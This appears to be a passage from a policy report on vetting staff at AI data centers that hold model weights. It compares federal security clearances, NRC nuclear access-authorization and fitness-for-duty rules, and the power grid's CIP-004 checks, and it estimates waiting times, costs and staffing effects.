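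These guidelines would work reasonably well for an AI data center. Foreign pressure, debt, dishonesty and careless handling of protected data are reasons to worry about someone who can copy model weights. But adjudicators assess the risk to the country, so an operator that also worries about theft for a domestic competitor would need its own additional checks.

DCSA then enrolls everyone who passes in continuous vetting, which searches records for new problems.

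### Appeals and the courts

When DCSA cannot approve a contractor's employee, the government sends a statement of reasons that lists its concerns. The employee has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. A government lawyer presents the case, and the employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses. The losing side can appeal to a board that looks for errors in the judge's decision and takes no new evidence. After a final denial, the employee must wait a year to reapply.

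These hearings follow from *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court sided with an engineer who lost his job because of statements from people he could not question. The next year, President Eisenhower created a hearing process for contractor employees, which still has exceptions for classified evidence and confidential sources.

Courts offer little beyond that. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan's job as a laborer at a submarine refit base in Washington state required a clearance. The Navy denied him one, citing his criminal record, his failure to disclose two earlier convictions, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because he could not do the job without a clearance.

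Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the board could not reconsider whether he deserved a clearance. It reasoned that nobody has a right to one, that the decision is a prediction about future behavior, and that the President's authority over classified information leaves that prediction to the executive branch. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

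Lower courts have applied *Egan* widely, including to many discrimination claims that would require a judge to second-guess a clearance decision. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims, and they can hold an agency to its own procedures. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has also allowed a discrimination claim based on knowingly false reports to security officials. In general, though, an employee who thinks the adjudicator misjudged the facts has no further recourse after the appeal board. The same deference makes it hard to challenge a politically motivated withdrawal of a clearance.

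It is unclear whether *Egan* would cover vetting under a compute license. The case was about classified information, which most data-center staff would never see. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended *Egan* to sensitive federal jobs without classified access. That same year, in *Toy v. Holder*, another appeals court refused to extend it to a supervisor's decision to bar someone from an FBI building. A law that created government vetting for data centers should therefore specify who hears appeals and what they may review. Otherwise, companies and employees will spend years litigating these questions.

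### Staff who need no classified information

The people at a commercial data center who most need vetting usually don't need access to classified information. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, prohibits agencies from granting clearances just to let people enter or move around a controlled area if the site can reasonably keep classified information away from them. This rule applies to a technician who replaces drives in a commercial server hall.

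Part 117 also limits how many people a cleared company may put forward. The company must request only the minimum number necessary and must not "establish a cache of cleared employees", as quoted in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers from a job board for cleared workers. An operator could not clear a few spare technicians in case someone resigned.

The government can't solve this by classifying a company's model weights. Under the executive order on classification, it can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. Weights trained for the Defense Department might qualify, but those of a company's own commercial model ordinarily would not.

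Some AI companies have cleared staff because the companies work on classified contracts. A company can get clearances for the people assigned to that work, but not for colleagues who look after a commercial model in the next hall. The Department of Homeland Security also sponsors clearances for some people at infrastructure companies so that they can receive classified warnings about threats. This sponsorship could cover an operator's security chief but is unlikely to cover its 80 hardware technicians.

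The government vets people for sensitive jobs that involve no classified information, but those are federal positions. To make clearances a condition of a compute license, Congress would probably have to create a new category of vetting for private staff. It has allowed similar vetting for access to nuclear material.

### The NRC's clearances for nuclear material

Most nuclear plants vet their own staff, but the NRC clears people who work with large amounts of weapons-usable material. Part 11 of Title 10, reproduced in the eCFR's *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access*, applies to "formula quantities" of special nuclear material, for example at least five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or two kilograms of plutonium. Few sites hold that much, and the main ones are two plants in Virginia and Tennessee that make fuel for naval reactors.

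The authorization is separate from a clearance for classified information, and the rule covers licensees' employees and contractors whether or not they see such information. The rule is therefore a precedent for the government to fully vet private staff because of what they could steal or sabotage.

The rule has two clearance levels, NRC-U and NRC-R. NRC-U requires a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret clearances. It covers jobs that would let someone steal the material or commit dangerous sabotage, including all security force jobs, management jobs with the power to change security procedures, and any job with unescorted access to the material, the vital areas or the alarm stations. NRC-R requires a Tier 3 investigation, the kind used for Secret clearances, and covers everyone else with unescorted access to the protected area.

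A compute license could borrow the test for the higher level, NRC-U. A job requires NRC-U if its holder could do the harm alone, by directing or coercing others, or by working with someone who does not hold NRC-U. In a data center, this test would catch a weakness in two-person approval. A storage administrator who needs a second person to release the weights would still belong in the top grade if that person is an unvetted contractor.

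The licensee lists these jobs in a security plan, which the NRC must approve. The licensee then applies for each person's clearance, sending an SF-86, fingerprints and a statement of why the job needs that level of clearance. DCSA investigates, and the NRC adjudicates under its own criteria. Disputed cases go to a hearing examiner and a review panel.

The licensee's side pays for all of this. The fee is DCSA's price for the investigation plus 90.2 percent of that price for the NRC's processing. If DCSA charged $5,000, one application would cost $9,510 and 100 would cost $951,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. For someone who already has a suitable federal clearance, the NRC charges a flat $95.

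Copying Part 11 would solve the problem of eligibility but leave others:

- **Legal authority.** The NRC relies on the Atomic Energy Act. A compute regulator would need a law that lets it demand these applications, pay DCSA to investigate private staff, and turn people down.
- **Waiting.** The NRC sends its cases to DCSA, so they compete with everyone else's. Part 11 also has no general interim authorization. People with certain existing clearances can start while the NRC processes their applications, but a newcomer has to wait.
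- **Existing staff.** When the rule began, people already in these jobs on October 28, 1985, could keep working while their applications were pending. A compute license would need a similar provision, or running sites would lose most of their administrators on the first day.
- **Renewal.** Part 11 requires a new application every five years for NRC-U and every ten for NRC-R. That is the older model of vetting. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, and now relies on continuous vetting. A new rule should start there.

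Part 11 works for a handful of sites with stable workforces, but nobody has tried it on an industry that is opening large new facilities every few months.

### The backlog and the published waiting times

The government's backlog of investigations peaked at about 725,000 cases in April 2018. Officials put it at about 290,000 in September 2024, although the council's charts now show 259,000 for that month. Jones found that the council had lowered earlier figures in this series by 8,000 to 32,000 cases without explanation, which could account for the difference.

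The backlog then fell quickly, to a low of 98,000 in January 2026, but has since grown. The Performance Accountability Council's main report counts 121,000 pending cases for the quarter that ended in June. Its companion document, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, gives more than 152,000 and attributes the rise to new demand from the military and other agencies, and to alerts about people who already have clearances. Investigations of those alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. They may explain much of the gap between the two totals, which the council doesn't reconcile.

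A compute license would add a few thousand data-center workers to this queue. They would lengthen it only slightly, but they would have to wait in it and compete with military recruits and intelligence staff for the same investigators.

Published waiting times vary so much that an operator could pick almost any number it liked. These are the main ones for Top Secret, or for the "High Risk" tier that includes it:

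| Average wait | Whose cases | Part of the process | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 days | All DCSA investigations, January to March 2026 | Investigation only | Fastest 90% |
| 82 days | All DCSA investigations, April to June 2026 | Investigation only | All |
| 148 days | Whole government, January to March 2026 | Start to finish | Fastest 90% |
| 227 days | Industry, October to December 2025 | Start to finish | Fastest 90% |
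| 243 days | Industry, reported in September 2026 | Start to finish | All |

The 57-day average comes from the second-quarter edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which called it part of the fastest performance in over a decade. Investigations had become faster since the summer of 2024, when Top Secret cases took 169 days on average, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*. But the 57-day average excludes the slowest tenth of cases and every step before and after the investigation.

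One quarter later, the council gave a different average for the same period, 90 days, still counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The first report described performance "by the end of the quarter", so its figure may have covered only the last few weeks. The average for all cases was 108 days.

Industry applicants wait longer, averaging 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret at the end of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). By September 2026, ClearanceJobs was reporting 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, based on figures from a government advisory committee meeting. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. For Secret, the same steps take 21, 59 and 117 days.

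The older averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases and the newer ones include every case, so comparing them doesn't show whether the process became faster or slower, even though the Top Secret average is 16 days longer. The newer averages are better for planning because an operator can't choose to hire only people whose cases go quickly.

Even if software cut every investigation to zero days, an industry applicant for a Top Secret clearance would still wait 146 days on average, mostly for adjudication. The government has begun to automate the simplest adjudications, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies use the service.

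Older figures are even less reliable. GAO checked 42 official timeliness statistics from spring 2024 and found that 36 were wrong, and a third of the 42 were off by 20 percent or more. DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest tenth of cases once, based on total time, and calculate every average from the rest. Most of the errors occurred because it also dropped the slowest tenth within each phase, which made every phase look faster. At one agency, the time to start a case was reported as 28 days but was actually 36.

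GAO chose its seven agencies deliberately, so its error rate may not hold for the whole government. But the faulty method affected 95 percent of clearances and made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. Officials say they corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward. Timing also started only when an applicant submitted the form, which could leave out as many as 15 days spent completing and correcting it.

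The National Background Investigation Services, the computer system meant to speed up vetting, is years late. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, expected to finish in 2019, and now aims for the end of fiscal year 2027. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, puts spending on the new system and the old ones at $2.4 billion through 2024, with another $2.2 billion expected by 2031. GAO considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, partly because the program has not worked out which tasks would delay the finish if they slipped.

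The project followed the 2015 theft from the Office of Personnel Management of vetting files on more than 22 million people. An operator that gives the government its staff's life histories relies on it to keep those records secure.

No law guarantees an applicant a decision by a certain date. Congress repealed a 60-day standard in 2023, and Jones notes that its replacement sets no number of days. A lapse in federal funding can also stop new requests. During the 43-day shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, DCSA said its office for industry could not submit new investigation requests until Congress passed a budget or a stopgap.

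### What the wait does to staffing

Suppose the illustrative site's 20 administrators and 80 hardware technicians all need Top Secret clearances, 20 of the 100 leave each year, and each replacement applies for clearance when the post becomes vacant. The average number of empty posts is the number of departures a year multiplied by the wait in years. That is about 13 posts with a 243-day wait (20 × 243/365) and fewer than two with an assumed 30-day wait.

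| Arrangement | Average wait | Posts empty on average |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, industry | 243 days | 13.3 |
| Secret, industry | 197 days | 10.8 |
| Half of hires transfer a clearance in 2 days, half wait 243 | 122.5 days | 6.7 |
| 80% start on an interim after 24 days, 20% wait 243 | 68 days | 3.7 |
| Assumed faster check | 30 days | 1.6 |

These numbers cover only the vetting. Recruitment also takes time, and some candidates will fail or give up. If one in ten dropped out this way at the end of the wait and the operator had to start again, the first row would rise to almost 15.

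The vacancies would affect technicians most. About 11 of their 80 posts would be empty, cutting the average number on duty from 19 to between 16 and 17. Under a rule that requires two people in the server halls, the site would go from nine working pairs to eight, before accounting for holidays and sickness.

An operator that expects about 20 people to leave each year could hire their replacements early and give them work outside the protected areas until their clearances arrive. At an assumed $150,000 per person per year, keeping 13 people waiting would cost about $2 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the present ban on clearing spare staff makes this difficult, so a compute rule should allow a small reserve. Some good engineers may also refuse to spend eight months away from the work they were hired for, even if they are paid.

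Opening a new site is harder than replacing people who leave, because all 100 staff need clearances at once. The operator would have to choose its staff at least eight months before the first protected system goes live, and earlier still if its facility clearance isn't finished. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar queue in September 2026 even at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the government's own networks.

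### Interim determinations and transfers

Interim determinations would fill most of the empty posts. The council reports that about 80 percent of people in federal vetting can start before a final decision, and that these early decisions averaged 24 days for High Risk cases in the spring of 2026. The fourth row of the table uses those figures, and the result is optimistic because both pool federal employees with contractors and the 80 percent comes from incomplete agency data. Jones points out that the government publishes no waiting time for the interim determination that contractors use.

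DCSA can grant the interim clearance only to US citizens, and only if nothing adverse has come up. It normally lasts no more than a year. DCSA can withdraw it if a problem emerges, and the person cannot appeal. If that person is one of the managers who must be cleared for the company to hold its own clearance, the company must remove them from the role or lose its interim facility clearance.

The security problem is more serious, because an interim clearance lets someone work before investigators have finished looking for the things that justified a government check. If a site gives a new administrator full access to the weights after 24 days, it takes on much of the risk that a 243-day process is meant to remove. It would be safer to let interim holders do ordinary hardware work beside a fully cleared colleague, and to restrict access to the encryption keys and checkpoint storage to people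 with final clearances. The site would then avoid most of the vacancies among technicians but few among administrators.

Hiring people who already have clearances avoids the wait without that risk. Agencies must generally accept one another's clearance decisions, and within the Defense Department a transfer took two days on average in the spring of 2026. If half of the illustrative site's recruits already had clearances, empty posts would fall from about 13 to about seven.

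The transfer can still go wrong. GAO surveyed agencies and contractors for a 2024 report on the difficulties they have with it and recommended eight changes. Continuous vetting has created a newer obstacle. In September 2026, a contractor's security director told the government's industry committee that unresolved alerts had kept some cleared employees from moving to new posts (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

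The supply of people with both a clearance and experience running large AI clusters is also limited. One company can fill its posts by hiring them from defense contractors, but if every licensed operator tries this, salaries will rise and the contractors will have to send replacements through the same clearance queue.

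## Running an operator program on the nuclear-plant model

US nuclear plants have vetted their own staff under federal rules since the early 1990s. The NRC published the main rule, section 73.56 of Title 10, in 1991, added stricter orders after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and rewrote the rule in 2009. Each plant runs its program to protect against an insider threat, according to the NRC's web summary *Access Authorization Programs*. A data-center operator could run a similar program without a federal sponsor, and its applicants would not have to join the government's clearance queue.

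The NRC, however, defines the threats that plants must defend against, and in a proposed rule it describes that definition as focused on non-state actors (NRC, 2026). An AI data center has to worry at least as much about foreign governments, which can wait years for a recruit with a clean record.

### One applicant, from consent form to badge

Suppose a network administrator who has never worked at a nuclear plant applies for unescorted access. The plant cannot start any check until she signs a consent form, which also lets it share what it learns with other plants. Under section 73.56 in the eCFR, she may withdraw her consent at any time, but the plant must then finish the checks already under way and make a record of the withdrawal available to other plants. An applicant therefore cannot hide a bad history by withdrawing when an investigator is about to find it.

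Next, she discloses her personal history, including any earlier refusal of access at another plant. Lying on the form or leaving out a refusal is reason enough to deny her access. To confirm her identity, the plant checks that her Social Security number is hers and compares her claimed identity with her fingerprint results. It would also check a foreign national's immigration status.

The employment check covers the past three years. For the most recent year, the plant must contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it must contact only the employer the applicant worked for longest in each calendar month. It must also establish what the applicant did while unemployed and, if she was a student, that she registered for classes and received grades.

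If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant notes the failure and confirms the job through another source. This keeps one slow personnel office from holding up the case. But the other source may know only that the applicant worked there, not why the applicant left.

Three years is also short compared with the ten or so on the government's form. An engineer fired four years ago for copying source code could pass the nuclear employment check if he never faced charges. A data center should probably look back further for people who can access the weights, even though older employers are harder to trace.

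The plant then reviews her full credit history and checks for signs that someone has misused her Social Security number. The rule sets no debt limit. If she has lived abroad and has less than seven years of credit history in the United States, the plant must document its attempts to get equivalent information from the other country. Her references must cover her reputation for trustworthiness, and they can't come from close relatives or people she lives with.

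Section 73.57, which FindLaw reproduces, covers the criminal-history check. The plant sends a worker's fingerprints to the NRC, which forwards them to the FBI and returns the results. Congress authorized this check in 1986 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. Data-center operators have no equivalent federal law for their technicians, so a license condition requiring the same check would probably need new legislation.

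The reviewing official must consider an applicant's entire criminal record but cannot refuse her solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or a dropped charge, or one more than a year old with no recorded outcome. Before refusing her over anything in the record, the plant must show her the record and give her at least ten days to start a challenge. If she disputes an entry, the plant cannot make a final refusal based on it until the FBI confirms or corrects it. Employees who already hold an active federal clearance do not need to be fingerprinted.

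Plants also report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the government's terrorist watchlist. Neither search is likely to reveal a foreign intelligence service's interest in the applicant, and this is the program's most serious gap for a site that holds model weights.

The psychological assessment starts with a standardized written test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the score thresholds in advance, and anyone whose results cross them must have a clinical interview. Network administrators must have the interview whatever their scores, because the rule classifies their job as critical. The assessment is designed to detect disturbances that could make someone unreliable, not whether they would sell a secret. Employment law also limits how far an ordinary company could copy it.

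Before getting access, a new applicant at a nuclear plant must pass a drug and alcohol test and an exam on recognizing worrying behavior in colleagues. The reviewing official may deny access as soon as disqualifying information turns up, but may not grant it until all the required information has been collected and evaluated. New applicants therefore have no equivalent of the interim clearance that lets defense contractors' staff start early.

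The rule requires the official to decide whether a person is "trustworthy and reliable" but doesn't list the offenses or debts that would disqualify them. That leaves room to judge each person fairly, but two plants could reach opposite decisions on the same file. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote more detailed guidance, which the NRC endorsed in 2004. A compute regulator would need similar guidance because AI companies have no shared practice.

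### Waiting times and costs

The plant can base its decision about an applicant only on information collected within the previous 30 calendar days. If her credit report arrives on the first day and her clinical interview happens on the 35th, the plant has to update the credit report before it can approve her. The limit gives the plant a strong reason to run the checks in parallel and decide quickly, though it does not guarantee her an answer within a month.

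The government publishes average waiting times for clearances, but the NRC does not appear to do so for plant applicants. Some indirect evidence suggests the wait is short. Plants take on many temporary workers for refueling outages, and could not bring them in quickly enough if vetting took eight months. The NRC recalls that some plants used to run their own drug-testing laboratories to process these workers quickly, but gave up the laboratories as outside ones became faster.

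A data center that copies the program could therefore reasonably plan for a wait of about 30 days, though this is not a measured result. At the illustrative site, that wait would leave between one and two of the 100 technical posts empty on average, compared with about 13 under a Top Secret clearance. Vetting would be slower in the first year, because the operator would have no trained reviewing official, no contracts with psychologists and no earlier files to draw on.

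Much of the nuclear program's speed comes from people who have been through it before. If a returning worker's access ended on good terms, the steps they must repeat depend on how long ago it ended.

| Time since access ended | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | Consent, personal history and identity only |
| 31 to 365 days | A background investigation, but the employment check can follow within five business days after access returns |
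| More than 365 days but less than three years | A background investigation covering the time since the last access, and a new psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Everything, as for a new applicant |

In the second row, the plant can take another five business days to finish if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing disqualifying from the past five years. If it still hasn't finished by then, it must withdraw access until it does. These rules suit contractors who move from site to site, and a data center will have many of them, but the rules work only if each site can trust the previous site's file.

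The cost per person is harder to estimate. The fingerprint fee combines the FBI's charge with an NRC processing charge. The plant must also pay for the investigation, the written test and any interview, the drug test, the training, and the staff who run the program. There is no official average for the total. Even at an assumed $2,000 a person, vetting the illustrative site's 160 privileged staff would cost $320,000, about a third of the $951,000 that clearing only 100 people could cost under the NRC's rule for weapons-usable material.

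For a small operator, the fixed costs would probably matter more than the price of each check. A site with 40 privileged staff needs a reviewing official, a secure file system and an auditor just as a site with 400 does, so small operators have a reason to share a program.

### Refusals, reviews and arbitrators

When a plant denies someone access or removes it for cause, it must explain why and let the person add information. If the person asks in writing, the plant must also hand over the material behind the decision, although it can withhold the names of sources. The person can then ask for an "impartial and independent internal management review", but has no access until the review is over.

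This is much less than a defense contractor's employee gets. There is no administrative judge and no right to question witnesses, and the reviewer works for the company that made the original decision. At a large utility, the reviewer might be a manager from another division. An AI company with one data center may struggle to find a senior manager who doesn't report to the executive who wants the case closed, so a compute license could allow an outside reviewer.

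Plant workers with a union contract have also been able to challenge a loss of access through their union, which files a grievance. If that fails, a neutral arbitrator hears the case. *Unescorted Access Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk*, an article by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), quotes a local official who calls the loss of access "essentially a career-ender", because no other plant will then hire the person.

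Whether an arbitrator may overturn a plant's decision has been in dispute for more than a decade. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled in *Exelon v. Local 15* that the NRC's regulations permit it. Morgan Lewis (2016) reported that the agency's staff disagreed and in late 2015 recommended a new rule that would leave the final decision to the plants. The commissioners told the staff to start work on the rule and to include a robust appeal process for workers.

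The staff then reviewed arbitrators' decisions. The union supplied 32 years of data, in which 371 of its members had lost their access and their jobs. Of these, 46 went to arbitration and 14 returned to work. The NRC's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019), the notice that ended the rulemaking, says none of those returns had harmed safety or security. The staff also put the net cost of a new rule at $4.5 million and found no significant benefit to offset it.

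The record is reassuring but limited, because the cases came from the union's local branches, the list may be incomplete, and 14 people are too few to reveal a rare danger. Arbitration seldom reversed a decision, since the 14 who returned were fewer than 4 percent of those who lost access.

In August 2019, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to end the rulemaking. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019) summarizes their reasons. Commissioner Baran argued that the NRC had allowed arbitration since 1991, when it said it never meant plants to abandon the review procedures in their union contracts. Commissioner Caputo dissented, arguing that the decision left the NRC's regulations in conflict because section 73.56 allows only a licensee to grant access.

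Exelon, which ran several plants, has already faced that conflict. An arbitrator ordered it to remove disqualifying information about a worker from the industry's shared database. Exelon complied, and the worker never came back. The NRC found that Exelon had violated rules requiring plants to keep such information, but did not issue a formal citation.

A compute license should state from the start whether an arbitrator can overturn a refusal of access. It could let the arbitrator award back pay or another job in the company but leave decisions about access to the reviewing official, or it could let the arbitrator restore access by applying the regulator's standard. In either case, the shared record should show both the refusal and any reversal, so that an operator never has to choose between obeying an arbitrator and obeying its regulator.

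### What an ordinary background check lacks

Any employer can hire a firm to look up court records and call references. The nuclear program differs mainly in that plants share the results. They enter each person's status in a database that NEI runs, and a plant can rely on information that another plant has gathered.

If a plant discovers something that casts doubt on a person's trustworthiness, it must, on the same day, tell the reviewing official at every other plant where that person has access. A contractor arrested in one state can therefore lose their badge in another by evening. A refusal at one plant also keeps a person out of the others, even as an escorted visitor.

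Shared records also spread mistakes. To guard against one kind, the rule bars a plant from reporting a suspension as a refusal if it suspended access only because a check was running late through no fault of the worker. Once the worker passes the check, the plant must remove anything that links the worker to the suspension.

AI companies would find it harder to share vetting records than nuclear plants do. They compete fiercely for a small group of engineers, and each company could use a common database to see who was applying to the others. A company might also be tempted to mark a departing engineer as a risk. A neutral body could hold the records and answer queries only from a reviewing official who has a signed release from the applicant. It could also tell applicants who had looked them up.

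Under the nuclear program, a plant can accept all or part of a contractor's vetting program, but the plant remains responsible for the quality of that vetting, and only the plant can grant access. When the contract ends, the contractor must hand over its vetting records. A large data-center supplier could likewise screen its engineers once, and each operator could then use the supplier's file to decide whether to grant them access.

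Audits make it reasonable to rely on someone else's file. A plant must have its whole program audited about every 24 months, and vetting services that contractors perform off site about every 12. The auditors must be independent of the people who run the program, and their findings go to senior management. Contracts must let the plant audit a screening company at any time, without notice, and take copies of its documents. Plants may share these audits, so a contractor with ten customers doesn't have to go through ten separate audits.

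People who handle vetting files need vetting too, because they could alter a file to get an accomplice through the gate or learn which employees are deep in debt. The rule therefore requires checks of identity, local criminal records, credit, three years of employment, and character for the outside investigators who collect information. People who evaluate the information or manage the databases, including the psychologists, must go through the plant's own program or a close equivalent. An AI company that sent its applicants' life histories to an ordinary screening firm would have no assurance that the firm's staff had been vetted this way unless it wrote these requirements into the contract.

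A compute regulator's own staff will also need access to data centers. Nuclear plants must grant unescorted access to anyone the NRC certifies as suitable, so a plant can't delay an inspector's entry by dragging out a background check.

### Drugs, alcohol and tired workers

Part 26 of Title 10 adds the fitness-for-duty program. Plants test people for drugs and alcohol before granting access, at random afterwards, and when someone seems impaired. They also test after certain accidents and to follow up on earlier violations, according to *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

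Each year, the operator must run at least half as many random tests as there are people in the program. It draws names at random and returns each person to the pool right after a test, so about 61 percent of staff would have no random test in a typical year. The tests deter staff because nobody can predict who will be picked next.

Contractors and vendors test positive two to three times as often as plant employees, according to about 35 years of reports to the NRC. The agency doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that long-serving employees are the ones who remain after colleagues who failed tests have left. The difference is a reason for data centers to hold contractors to the same standard as staff rather than assume that the contractors' employer has dealt with the problem.

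Some people also try to cheat the drug tests, and detected attempts account for about 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. Most hand over a specimen that isn't theirs, such as synthetic urine, which they can do because they provide it in private. The NRC wants to let plants test saliva in all cases, since a collector can watch the whole procedure.

Nuclear plants punish cheating on a drug test more severely than failing one. Someone who fails for the first time loses access for at least 14 days, and a second failure means at least five years. Someone who tries to cheat loses access permanently. A data center could treat dishonesty as the more serious offense throughout its program, for example by treating a hidden debt as worse than a disclosed one.

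The testing laboratories also make mistakes, so every quarter a plant sends its laboratory at least ten specimens with known contents, disguised as ordinary ones. The NRC says these checks reveal unsatisfactory work every year, including failures to detect drugs. An operator could check its background-screening firm the same way, by submitting a few volunteers whose histories contain known discrepancies and counting how many of the discrepancies the firm finds.

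Part 26 also limits working hours for people whose fatigue could do the most harm. The NRC's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs* lists licensed reactor operators, maintenance technicians and security officers as examples. They may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days, with at least ten hours off between shifts.

At a data center, impairment is a smaller danger than theft. A drunk technician might wreck a rack of servers or cut the power to a hall, but could not release radiation. Someone stealing model weights is likely to be sober. Drug use could still create debts or secrets that an outsider could exploit, but random testing is an indirect way to find those. Testing would also put off some engineers, especially where state law protects cannabis use outside work.

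A narrower program would make more sense. For-cause testing is useful for everyone with privileged access, because supervisors need a way to act when someone seems unfit to be in the server hall. Random testing is easiest to justify for armed guards and people who switch high-voltage equipment. At the illustrative site, testing the 60 security officers at the nuclear rate would take 30 random tests a year, compared with 80 for all 160 privileged staff.

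Limits on working hours deserve wider use than drug tests. Administrators may stay up all night when a training run fails, and a tired person asked to approve a colleague's command may do so without reading it, which defeats the purpose of the two-person rule. An operator could bar people from approving sensitive commands after, say, 12 hours on duty, and have the system enforce the limit.

### The NRC's 2026 proposal

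On June 26, 2026, the NRC proposed to loosen many of these requirements as part of a broad revision of its security rules. An executive order of May 2025 had told it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The main changes to vetting and testing are these:

| Requirement | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Random drug and alcohol tests for most plant employees | 50% a year | 25% a year |
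| Repeat credit checks | Every three or five years | None |
| Audits of the plant's own vetting program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors' off-site vetting services | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Keeping vetting records after access ends | Five years | Three years |
| Full vetting program at a new plant | Before fuel enters the protected area | Before fuel goes into the reactor |

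The 25 percent rate would apply only to the plant's own employees, and Pillsbury notes that those with critical safety or security jobs would stay at 50 percent, as would contractors and vendors. The NRC justifies the cut by the low rates at which plant employees fail tests or try to cheat. The lower rate would raise the share of affected employees who go a year without a random test from about 61 to 78 percent. If testing is part of the reason so few of them fail, reducing it could weaken that deterrent. The existing data can't show whether it would, because plants have tested both groups throughout.

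The NRC says that the first credit check is important but that repeating it adds little. It expects updated criminal records and colleagues' observations to reveal problems more effectively. That may be right for sabotage, but data-center operators should be slower to accept it, because their insiders have something they could sell, and new debts are among the few signs of a financial motive that appear in records.

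The agency's main reason for extending the audit intervals is cost, and it argues that its own inspections would still provide oversight. A new compute regulator could not make that argument because it would have no experienced inspectors at first. The operators' programs would also be untried, so the current intervals are the better ones to copy.

The later starting point for new plants also does not suit data centers, because accelerators need protection from the day they arrive. The NRC allows the delay because it considers fresh fuel no more dangerous in storage at the site than it was on the truck.

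Another part of the proposal is more useful to a data center. Plants identify "target sets", the groups of equipment that an attacker would have to disable to cause a serious release of radiation. A plant that showed that no attacker could cause such a release could follow a lighter program, with no psychological assessments and only basic guidance on reporting odd behavior. It would have to show this without relying on guards, alarms or quick action by its operators.

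A compute regulator could apply the same test to theft. An operator would have a case for lighter vetting of its technicians if it could show that nobody at the site can obtain usable weights, because the data stays encrypted and the keys never leave hardware that the staff cannot open. Cameras and patrols would not support that case, since they depend on the people the operator wants to exempt. The operator would also have to deal separately with staff who could shut the site down.

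The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Including the agency's own small savings, that is roughly $45 million to $52 million a year, or about $500,000 per US reactor. The total includes savings from changes to guard forces, training and much else, so the savings from lighter vetting alone must be smaller.

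In the NRC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would eliminate unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a research and advocacy group, disagrees. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), UCS's nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, says the proposal's clear aim is to save reactor owners money.

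Lyman's main objections are that plants could replace their armed responders with local police, and that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks causing radioactive releases worse than that of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The statement is a serious criticism of the package, but it doesn't cover drug tests, credit checks or vetting audits, and it offers no evidence on whether the lighter vetting would let more bad applicants through.

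The rule is not yet final. Public comments closed on July 27, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the agency's schedule, lists January 12, 2027, as the expected date. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the executive order. Plants must follow the current requirements for now, and anyone drafting a compute license should check which version they are copying.

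### The lighter check on the power grid

Regulators require much less vetting for the electricity grid than for nuclear plants. NERC's mandatory standard for utilities, CIP-004, requires a check called a personnel risk assessment for people who have electronic access, or unescorted physical access, to the more important control systems.

| Check | Nuclear plant | CIP-004 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required | Required |
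| Criminal history | FBI fingerprint search | Search covering seven years, based on where the person has lived |
| Employment, credit and references | Required | Not required |
| Psychological assessment | Required | Not required |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Required | Not required |
| Repeat criminal check | Every three or five years | Every seven years |
| Industry-wide bar after a refusal | Yes | No |

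The utility decides which criminal records should count against a person. If it can't search the full seven years, it searches what it can and documents why it couldn't search the rest. Contractors and vendors need the same assessment, and the utility must have a way to verify that they have had it.

CIP-004 is stricter about managing access than about investigating people. Staff need security training before they get access and again at least every 15 months. Each quarter, the utility must confirm that everyone with active access has a record authorizing it. When someone leaves, the utility must remove their unescorted physical access and remote login access within 24 hours. A data center could adopt these rules almost unchanged, and they would catch forgotten accounts, which background checks don't look for.

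The grid's check is a weak test of trustworthiness. A spy or a bribed engineer usually has no criminal record, and an applicant with ruinous debts would pass. NERC gave insider threats the highest rating in its January 2026 assessment, after many years of these checks.

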